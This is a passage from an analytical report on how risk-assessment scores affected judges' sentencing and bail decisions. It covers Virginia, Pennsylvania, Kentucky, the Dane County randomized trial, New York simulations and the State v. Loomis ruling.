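An effect at the cut-off does not show whether the score reduced imprisonment overall. To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for eligible defendants and for defendants the score did not cover, such as people convicted of assault or burglary. Suppose the share going to custody fell from 80% to 76% among eligible defendants and from 82% to 78% among the others. Because both rates fell by four percentage points, something else must have lowered them, and the score would have had no effect. The comparison assumes that, without the score,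 the two groups' sentences would have continued to move in parallel, as they had in the years before it.

The 2019 paper estimated effects close to zero on both incarceration and sentence length. The 2023 appendix, using about 64,700 cases from the two years before and the two years after the change, estimated that incarceration was 1 percentage point higher and sentences about 4% longer for eligible defendants. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and neither is evidence of fewer people in prison. In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the diversion rate had gone from 34% to 33%.

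The tick made judges more lenient at the cut-off, so they must have become harsher towards defendants without one for the overall figure to stay flat. The 2019 estimates suggest they did, with sentences rising by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and falling by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. The legislature had meant the score only to spare people prison, but judges and prosecutors seem to have treated an empty box as a warning.

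Neither version of the study found clear evidence that reoffending fell, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should at least have reduced it. In 2019 the main estimate was a statistically significant rise of about 1 percentage point in the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years, though a few other measures suggested fewer new charges after five or seven years. In the 2023 appendix, the main estimate is a rise of 0.8 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.9, and the other measures no longer suggest fewer charges. Announcing the final article in January 2024, Stevenson wrote that the data could rule out "even small declines in recidivism".

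One possible explanation is that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend after release, which would cancel out the crimes it prevented while they were inside. Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off tests this, because more of those above it went to jail or prison. Those just above were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. Prison therefore seems to have reduced crime by people near the cut-off, but its effect may be different for people with much higher scores.

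The score might also predict badly. The 2023 appendix gives it an AUC of 0.579, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for common tools. Stevenson and Doleac built another model using a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and gave it more facts about each defendant, including race. Its AUC was only 0.591. They think the low figures partly reflect the people assessed. A tool's AUC is higher when those people differ widely, such as a 70-year-old released after four decades in prison and a teenager with a drug conviction, but Virginia's score has to rank people who mostly resemble each other. The 2019 paper found that, among defendants who stayed out of custody, the tenth with the highest scores had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points above that of the lowest tenth. This is useful, but judges may have already known much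 of it from the criminal record.

### Leniency to the young

Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is that judges were not trying to imprison the riskiest people. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so being young raises the risk score heavily, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. In the 2019 paper, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. In the 2023 appendix, defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

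Judges offset much, but not all, of the harm that following the score would have done to young people. After 2002, young people became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%.

A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old despite a high score may accept that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame, or fear what prison would do to him. Not every one of these overrides is therefore an error of prediction. Earlier studies often assumed that judges were trying to predict crime and doing it badly. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that those studies may have overestimated how much an algorithm could improve on judges.

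### Race

The score does not include race, but Black and white defendants differ on other factors that it does include. Among people for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The 2019 paper reports this as a relative difference of 26%, which implies that about 53% of the white defendants and 42% of the Black defendants were rated low-risk. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

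Even so, the researchers found no change in the racial gap in sentences across the state. Their explanation is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a score that worked against them made little difference. The 2019 estimates could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

The racial gap did widen in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score. Black defendants there became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than white defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac called this a red flag but hesitated to generalise from it, since judges who respond more to the score may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Judges' discretion protected young defendants but seems to have hurt Black defendants, who in the 2023 appendix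 got sentences about 12% longer than other people with the same score and the same recommended sentence before the same judge.

### If every judge had obeyed

The researchers also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. They had to define what counted as following a recommendation, because diversion can mean probation or a shorter jail term, and because the worksheet does not recommend a new sentence for people above the cut-off. The 2023 appendix gives four versions of the simulation. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance of going to jail or prison, and the column for people under 23 gives the change relative to older defendants.

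| Sentence for low-risk people | Sentence for everyone else | All eligible defendants | Under-23s, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time in custody | What the judge actually gave | −19 | +12 |
| No custody if the guidelines call for jail, 12 months in jail if they call for prison | What the judge actually gave | −7 | +8 |
| No custody if the guidelines call for jail, 12 months in jail if they call for prison | Average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | +5 | +11 |
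| No time in custody | Average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | −7 | +16 |

Three of the four versions would have kept more people out of custody, as the legislature intended. The third version would have increased incarceration because it averages the sentences of people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them and released others, the average is a short prison term, which the simulation then gives to all of them.

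All four versions would have increased young defendants' sentences by two to four times as much as actually happened. Under the first, Black defendants' sentences would have grown by about 18% relative to those of white defendants, while the other three show no clear effect on racial disparities. The biggest difference in emphasis between the two papers is that the 2019 paper used its simulation mainly to study gaps by race and age, while the final article presents strict adherence as a trade-off, with less incarceration but longer sentences for young people.

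These figures depend on the worksheets staying the same if a tick guaranteed probation. Prosecutors would then have good reason to charge an offence that the score does not cover, or to settle the sentence in a plea deal before anyone filled in a worksheet. Court staff already completed the assessment in only about 70% of apparently eligible cases, and the commission's staff told the researchers that completion was less likely when a plea deal fixed the sentence. The simulation also does not estimate how many crimes the released people would have committed.

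### Why judges stopped paying attention

The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35% to 40% by 2017. The effect may have faded because the attention and training that come with a new tool tapered off, or because judges tried the score and found it unhelpful.

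Surveys and interviews suggest that many judges never relied on the risk score. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges' use of it varied widely and that their attitudes were divided. One judge dismissed it by saying, "I also don't go to psychics". In the statewide survey, which Stevenson and Doleac also cite, only half of the judges said that they always or almost always considered the result, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

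A lack of alternatives to prison was part of the problem, along with doubts about prediction. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018), John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett reported that a strong majority of Virginia judges agreed that the risk of reoffending should play a part in sentencing eligible offenders. A strong majority also thought their area had too few alternatives to prison. Judges whom Metz and colleagues interviewed for *Risk and Resources* (2019) made similar complaints. Sentencing records support them, since judges were more likely to divert low-risk people in counties that offered services such as mental health treatment. A judge who agrees that a defendant is low-risk may still choose jail if the nearest treatment programme is two hours away and has a waiting list.

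Most judges in the 2018 survey opposed having to give a written reason for refusing to divert a low-risk person. Such a rule would presumably have put more pressure on judges who ignored the score without thinking about it. It would also have put pressure on judges who knew that no programme was available, though they could have written the same short reason every time.

### A more favourable study of the same state

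Researchers led by Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, studied over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia and reached a more favorable conclusion. According to the university's announcement, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendation made low-risk people more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. The announcement calls the tool AI software, but it is the same list of points.

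These effects are compatible with the findings of Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that a tick led to milder sentences. The disagreement is about the total effect. Studying only the people who get the recommendation leaves out the harsher sentences given to those who don't, and in Virginia these seem to have cancelled out the reductions.

Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. Among people recommended for an alternative punishment, about 14% reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with nearly 26% when the judge imprisoned them. But judges may well have imprisoned people who looked more dangerous for reasons that the score missed, such as a drug habit or threats to a victim. If so, the gap shows that judges have useful information of their own, which is nearly the opposite of Ho's conclusion. In Stevenson and Doleac's comparison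 at the cut-off, which avoids this problem, people with lighter sentences got more new charges.

Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative, judges refused it more often to Black defendants than to similar white defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to get an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The 2019 paper found no statistically significant racial difference among people with low scores, but did find one among people with the highest. Ho proposes that judges pause and reconsider when they are about to depart from the recommendation. That asks less of a judge than requiring a written reason would, and it would probably do most good if judges also reviewed how their refusals were distributed between groups.

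### A score that could only add time

Virginia's commission also built a separate score for people convicted of rape or sexual assault, which took effect on 1 July 2001. The commission used the records of 579 felony sex offenders to predict whether a person would be arrested for a new sexual offense or other crime against a person within five years of release. The factors include age, education, employment, the offender's relationship with the victim and earlier treatment for mental illness or drug use.

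This score can raise the top of the recommended range but never lower it. The top rises by 50% for defendants who score above the first of three cut-offs, by 100% above the second and by 300% above the third. If the guidelines had recommended up to ten years, the new top of the range would be 15, 20 or 40 years, and a judge could impose that sentence without giving written reasons.

Defendants just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the change, and people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Sentences for people with low scores must have fallen more in total than sentences for people with high scores rose, although the guidelines' recommendations for people with low scores had not changed.

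Stevenson and Doleac favor political cover as the explanation. A judge may face public anger and lose the job if someone given a light sentence commits another rape, but faces no such risk for imprisoning someone who would have been harmless. If the person reoffends, the judge can point to a low score as a second opinion. Several judges told the researchers they thought this way. It is hard to see how the score could instead have taught judges that sex offenders are less dangerous than they had believed, because it only ranks people against each other and gives no reoffending rates.

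For sexual assault, sentences rose sharply. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) attribute the difference to the design of the guidelines, because for this offence the score could also raise the bottom of the range. When it did, a judge who wanted to be lenient had to go below the range and explain why. The same judges, using the same score, gave shorter sentences where leniency needed no explanation and longer ones where it did. The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison of two crimes, but it is among the clearest signs in this literature that a duty to give reasons affects how judges use a score.

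### Pennsylvania's prompt to find out more

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature told the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk score for judges, partly to help them find candidates for alternatives to prison. The commission worked on it for most of the next decade. Critics argued at public hearings that the drafts would carry racial differences in policing into sentences, and some judges and lawyers also objected. In response, the commission reduced the score's role.

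Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, in use since 2020, uses a short list of facts, mainly age, sex and criminal record, to identify people whose risk is unusually low or high. In those cases it prompts the judge to get more information before sentencing, typically a pre-sentence report with a fuller assessment of the person's risks and needs. It makes no recommendation for people in between, and it does not propose a sanction for anyone.

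Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania's criminal courts and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored these recommendations. Some called the instrument "useless", "boring" or "a waste of time". Pruss looked to the way the courts and the commission operated to explain these reactions. She found that distrust of algorithms and fear that machines will take over professional work, which researchers often cite as reasons, did not account for what the judges told her.

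The effect of the advice depended largely on local custom about pre-sentence reports. In a county where judges order a report for every serious case, advice to get one is redundant. If judges rarely order them, perhaps because probation officers are short of time or plea deals settle most sentences, a prompt on a form does not add officers or give anyone a reason to reopen a deal. The commission's concessions mattered too, because removing the features that critics feared most also removed most of what a judge might have used. Finally, the commission did not inform judges effectively about the instrument.

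Pruss concluded that such instruments take a lot of resources and have not shown benefits in practice. Her study supports that conclusion for Pennsylvania in the instrument's first years, but it does not show that the critics' campaign failed. If the critics mainly worried that a score would lengthen the sentences of Black defendants, an instrument that judges ignore is much safer than the early drafts, even if it is a poor use of public money.

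### Why one score changed sentences and the other did not

The most obvious difference between the two instruments is what the judge has to do. A judge in Virginia can follow the recommendation immediately by choosing probation instead of six months in jail, and a busy judge may even save time. Pennsylvania's recommendation creates work, because someone has to write a report, which may delay the sentencing. The judge then has to read the report and still has no recommended sentence.

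Virginia's judges are also unlikely to miss the result. State law requires the worksheets in felony cases that the guidelines cover, and judges must announce in court that they have reviewed them. The box is directly under the range that the judge is about to use. Prosecutors and defence lawyers see it too, so a ticked box may have changed sentences through plea negotiations even where the judge ignored it. Pennsylvania's instrument depended much more on a judge noticing the prompt and deciding to act on it.

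Protection from political criticism probably helped as well. A Virginia judge who grants probation to a low-risk thief has followed an official recommendation, and the sentence counts as compliant. Pennsylvania's prompt offers less protection because it does not endorse a milder sentence, and a judge who reads "low risk" and sentences without the report has ignored the advice.

Neither state made judges explain why they declined, so that cannot explain the difference. It may explain what the two states have in common, since Virginia's score also lost much of its influence within a few years. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a score is unlikely to carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. But in their simulation, following the recommendations more closely in Virginia would have sent more young people to jail.

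The contrast between the states may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence from Virginia covers tens of thousands of sentences, while the evidence from Pennsylvania comes from 23 interviews. Judges do not always know what influences them. Many Virginia judges said that they did not rely on the score, yet the state's records showed an effect. A similar study of Pennsylvania's sentences might find a small effect there too.

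## Kentucky and Wisconsin: risk scores in bail decisions

Virginia and Pennsylvania did not assign the risk score to cases at random, so researchers had to infer its effect from dates and cut-offs or ask judges about it. A cleaner method is to show judges the score in a random half of cases and withhold it in the rest. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first trial of this kind with real judges, which studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin.

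A bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person until trial, and on what conditions. American judges can often demand money bail, a sum the person must deposit to leave jail. The judge mainly must predict whether the person will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Court records later show how released people behaved. Since no court has convicted the person yet, the judge should not weigh blame or punishment.

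A sentencing judge has to weigh more than predicted risk, so risk scores have a better chance of helping with bail decisions. If they help little with bail, they probably won't help sentencing judges much either, but success with bail would not show that they improve sentences.

### Kentucky's presumption of release

Kentucky's courts have scored people after arrest since 1976, but judges did not use the scores consistently. In June 2011 a new state law required them to consider the score in every bail decision. It also created a presumption that anyone with a low or moderate score should be released without paying money, and a judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason. The legislature wanted to reduce the cost of a growing jail population.

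The form in use at the time had 12 questions, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces them with their points. Suppose the police arrest a man who already has a case pending, which adds seven points. He has an earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified local address, each worth two. His total of 13 is the highest moderate score, so the law recommends releasing him without payment. If he also cannot show sufficient means of support, he gets one more point and a high rating, for which the law makes no recommendation.

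Judges made these decisions by telephone, usually in a few minutes and without the defendant. A court employee described the arrest and gave the risk level but not the points. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk".

Stevenson was the first to study Kentucky's reform. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report in their brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the release rate for people with low and moderate scores rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the presumption. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the law. The median judge granted release without money to 37% of these defendants, overriding the presumption about two times in three. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did.

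Judges' bail decisions changed more than the release rate did. Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that release without money bail became about 15 percentage points more common for people with low and moderate scores, from a base of 31%. Both can be true because many people pay their bail. Before the reform, about 63% of these defendants got out although judges excused only about 31% from paying, so roughly half of those who got out must have had a money condition. Some of the people who benefited from the new presumption would probably have paid and gone home anyway. The reform spared them the cost but did not lead to many more releases.

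A judge's bail decision can keep people who cannot pay in jail until trial. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom the police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not raise the money and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky's reform is unusually useful for research because it added a recommendation without changing the scoring form. Judges could already learn whether a person was low, moderate or high risk. If a recommendation works only by informing judges about risk, the new one should have had no effect.

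Albright tested this by comparing defendants near the cut-off. After the law took effect, defendants just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. A gap of 6.1 points already existed before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because more of the people above the cut-off had felony convictions. That leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly half over the 16% of people just above the cut-off who were released without money bail.

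The law also required judges who had ignored the risk level to consider it, which could account for some of the 7.6 points. Albright estimated that judges had used the level in about 81% of cases before the reform, and therefore lowered the effect size to 6.2 points. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) puts the effect at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

Albright's explanation is political cover. When the legislature has recommended release, a judge can pass some of the blame for a later crime on to it. Judges in New York have told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Political cover may also account for the shorter sentences in Virginia's rape cases.

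The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Kentucky introduced the recommendation together with the duty to give a reason, and Albright's comparison cannot separate their effects. Having to give a reason, even in a few words on the telephone, may have been enough to make a busy judge accept the default.

The cut-off was also a policy choice. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, while judges had been releasing only about 32% without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below four, instead of below 14. With the same form and predictions, a cut-off of two would have recommended release for fewer defendants than judges were already releasing.

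### Race and departures from the recommendation

Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

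The scores explain only part of this gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, mostly because more of them had missed court before or had felony or violent convictions. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, and a gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

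Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful the share is above 30%. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller for every 10 points higher the Black share of that judge's defendants was. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. So there is little evidence that individual judges applied the recommendation differently by race, although judges as a group did.

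Judges in the more diverse counties may have thought the recommendation gave them less protection from criticism, been more experienced, or seen more released people fail to return. In Virginia the racial gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score, whereas in Kentucky it widened because the judges who saw the most Black defendants responded least.

### Release without a judge

Kentucky has also run a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut the total time they spent in jail by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

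This is a much bigger change than the 4-point rise in releases under the presumption, although it involved different people and was measured in jail time, not release rates. Like Louisiana's parole cut-off, the programme was a binding rule, but it favoured release. A wrong decision under it usually meant that someone missed a court date, while a wrong decision under Louisiana's rule can mean years in prison.

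Advice may also work better where judges have reason to want the same outcome as the legislature. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a wider bail reform that included a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac point out that governors appoint New Jersey's judges and that the governors at the time supported the reform. Kentucky elects its judges, who have more to fear from voters if they appear lenient.

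### The Dane County trial

The Wisconsin trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a person on nine facts. Most concern criminal history and earlier missed court dates, and age is the only demographic fact. The assessment gives a score from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with local considerations, such as how much risk the county is willing to accept, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, with no payment.

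In Dane County, a clerk numbered each case as it came in. Nobody else knew the next number, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get a particular one. Staff calculated the risk scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge could accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

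The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed its first 12 months, counting only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. The table compares the two groups.

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required only a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Person missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Person was involved in a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
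| Person was involved in a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge required only a signature in 705 cases in each group. Missed court dates and new crimes hardly differed either. With samples of this size, the trial could easily have missed a difference of up to about four percentage points in the first two rows. Imai and colleagues saw some signs that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores, but they treated these findings as suggestive because the data were preliminary. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

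The last row comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it. If two people decided independently, and one required only a signature in 75% of cases and the other in 64%, they would agree about 57% of the time by chance. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

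The overall bail rate did not change despite that 5.6-point difference. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge chose one in 89% of cases with the printout and 85% without it. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required cash in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without it. The printout therefore shifted cash bail from some people to others. If the recommendation had been much better than the judge at identifying risky people, this shift should have reduced the number who missed court or committed crimes, but it did not.

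Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six bail tools, including the Public Safety Assessment. These tools are about as accurate as the ones that courts use at sentencing.

### The missing outcomes

Finding out whether the score or the judge decides better requires knowing how every arrested person would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe for people who stay in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

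In this invented example, 100 people are arrested, and everyone who gets cash bail stays in jail. The proportions are close to those in Dane County.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | People | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 55 | 14 |
| Release | Jail | 20 | 8 |
| Jail | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jail | Jail | 15 | Unknown |

The judge releases 75 people, of whom 22 miss court. Let *x* be the number of people in the third row who would have missed court. The judge has made 22 mistakes by releasing people and 10 − *x* by jailing people needlessly, or 32 − *x* in total. A judge who followed the score would have released 14 + *x* people who miss court and needlessly jailed the 12 people in the second row who came back, for a total of 26 + *x* mistakes. The fourth row does not affect the comparison, because the judge's decisions there match the score's recommendations.

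Following the score therefore produces 2*x* − 6 more mistakes than the judge made. That is six fewer mistakes if none of the ten people would have missed court, the same number if three would have, and 14 more if all ten would have.

Released people with the same recommendation may be a poor guide to *x*, the number of the ten jailed people who would have missed court, because the judge jailed those ten despite their low scores. About a quarter of the released people missed court (14 of 55). At that rate, *x* would be 2.5 and the score would have made one fewer mistake than the judge. If the judge jailed the ten because of a threat described in the police report, *x* could be six or seven, and the judge did much better than the score. If the judge simply disliked their manner, *x* could be one.

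### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County trial to compare judges deciding without the score, judges deciding with it, and the county simply following the recommendation.

Random assignment solves the problem for the first two, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would return to court if released. If the judge released fewer of these people when the score was available, the judge must have demanded cash from correspondingly more. The difference in needless bail can therefore be calculated from the released people alone.

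In the trial, when the judge did not have the score, 51.6% of people got a signature bond and kept their court dates, and 23.1% got one and missed a date. With the score, the figures were 51.1% and 23.3%. The judge with the score therefore made about 0.6 more needless demands for cash per 100 people and 0.2 more releases that ended in a missed date, or about 0.8 more mistakes in total. The same calculation gives 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 people for new crimes and 2.0 more for new violent crimes. All three differences are well within the margin of error, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

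The third way of deciding, following the recommendation alone, is harder to assess because no one in the trial received bail by formula. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results, as in the invented example, where the score could make anywhere from six fewer mistakes to 14 more. They could still conclude that following the recommendation alone would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made, with or without the score, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would also have been harsher, because when the judge and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually the one for cash bail. The researchers also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too, though a 2024 test is little evidence about later models.

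The finding against the score depends on how the score was turned into a recommendation. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Only about 6% of people were involved in a new violent crime, so a rule that requires cash from more than a third of people will mostly require it needlessly, however well the score ranks them. A cut-off that recommended cash bail less often might have produced a better result with the same score.

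The comparison also gives a needless demand for cash bail the same weight as a missed court date or a new crime. A county that cares much more about preventing crime might prefer the harsher rule. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county gives enough weight to missed court dates and new crimes.

### Simulated gains in New York

The most optimistic estimate of what an algorithm could do for bail comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past arrests to predict who would fail to appear in court, then simulated letting it choose whom to jail. The model could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime, or jailed the same number and cut crime by up to 25%. Their main analysis counts missed court dates as crime.

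One method Kleinberg and colleagues used to deal with the selective labels problem relies on differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people, of whom 25 miss court. A stricter judge releases 80, of whom 21 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released people, whose outcomes they know, and use the model to pick the ten riskiest to jail. If seven of those ten had missed court, 18 of the remaining 80 did. Jailing those ten would bring the total jailed to 20, the same as under the strict judge, but three fewer people would miss court.

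This works only for people whom the lenient judge released. To calculate the largest gains, the researchers had to estimate how some jailed people would have behaved from the behaviour of released people with similar records. If judges jail people for good reasons that the record does not show, those estimates make the model look better than it is. The comparison between judges suggests this does not account for all the gain.

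The New York result is compatible with the one from Dane County. Kleinberg and colleagues used a more complex model and limited it to jailing no more people than the judges did, while the Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail for more people than the judge did. Their simulation also assumes that courts follow the model's recommendations. In Kentucky the median judge overrode the recommendation in about two thirds of cases, so a court that adopted the New York model as advice would probably get only a fraction of the simulated gain.

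### Overrides that beat the algorithm

The simulations show what happens if nobody overrides the algorithm, but some overrides may be worth keeping. Crystal Yang, who also studied differences between federal judges, examined this question with the economists Victoria Angelova and Will Dobbie in a study of bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation.

They, too, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. As an invented example, suppose that judges who release 80% of people with low scores see 17 missed court dates per 100 people, and judges who release 90% see 19.5. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 22, so about 22% of people with low scores would miss court if nobody overrode the recommendation.

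If 22 of every 100 people with low scores would miss court when released, a judge who jailed 20 of them at random would catch about four of the 22. If a judge jails 20 and 16 of the 80 people released miss court, the other six must be among those jailed. That is 30% of the 20, so the judge is using information the score leaves out. A colleague who also jails 20, but sees 18 of the 80 people released miss court, has caught only four, about as many as random choice would.

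Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Albright cites another finding by the same researchers, that judges become harsher after the police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

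If a court banned overrides, its bail decisions would probably become more accurate on average, but it would lose the benefit of its best judges' knowledge. It might do better to show each judge how their own overrides turned out, which judges rarely learn. Calculating this takes many cases per judge and something close to random assignment of cases, which a small county may not have.

The method would also be harder to use at sentencing, where a judge who overrides a low score may be weighing blame instead of risk.

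## State v. Loomis: the score as one factor among others

Wisconsin judges see risk scores at sentencing as well as at bail hearings. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), probably the best known American ruling on risk scores, a defendant argued that their use at sentencing violated his constitutional rights. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score as one factor among others, as long as it does not determine the sentence.

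### The case

Prosecutors in La Crosse believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five crimes. Loomis said that he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

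The pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program sold by Northpointe. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen it in 2012 to help staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis's ratings were high on all three. The printout also listed 21 questions with his answers, which recorded 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

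The report cautioned that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation. His stated reasons were the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. Horne also treated the shooting charges as a reason for a harsher sentence. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half.

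Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Horne refused, explaining that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced the other evidence.

### Three arguments about due process

Loomis relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Wisconsin judges must base sentences on accurate information, and defendants have a right to check it. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighs each fact, so Loomis argued that he could not check his scores. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers and offer other evidence that the scores were wrong, and that he and Horne had seen the same printout.

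This reply deals with errors in the facts about a defendant, but not with errors in the weights the formula gives them. The 23-year-old in the invented example at the start of this report could check that his age and earlier conviction were recorded correctly. Without the formula, he could not know that the conviction counted for twice as much as his age, or ask whether it should.

The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was also mixed. A New York study found it satisfactory, but a 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second Californian study, in 2010, found the general scale acceptable but not the violence scale. Nobody had completed a study in Wisconsin.

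Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the program. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. Abrahamson also cited research in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If that is right, a state could use a short formula printed on a worksheet, as Virginia does, instead of a secret one, with little or no loss of accuracy.

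Loomis's second argument was that a score describes a group, while a judge must sentence an individual. His expert witness compared COMPAS to insurers' ratings of groups of drivers. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence. The court agreed that letting a score determine the sentence would raise a due-process problem, but reasoned that a score considered along with other evidence gives the judge more information about the defendant. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

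The court was probably right to reject this argument, because judges generalise from groups even without a score. A judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to offend again is relying on what other people with long records have done.

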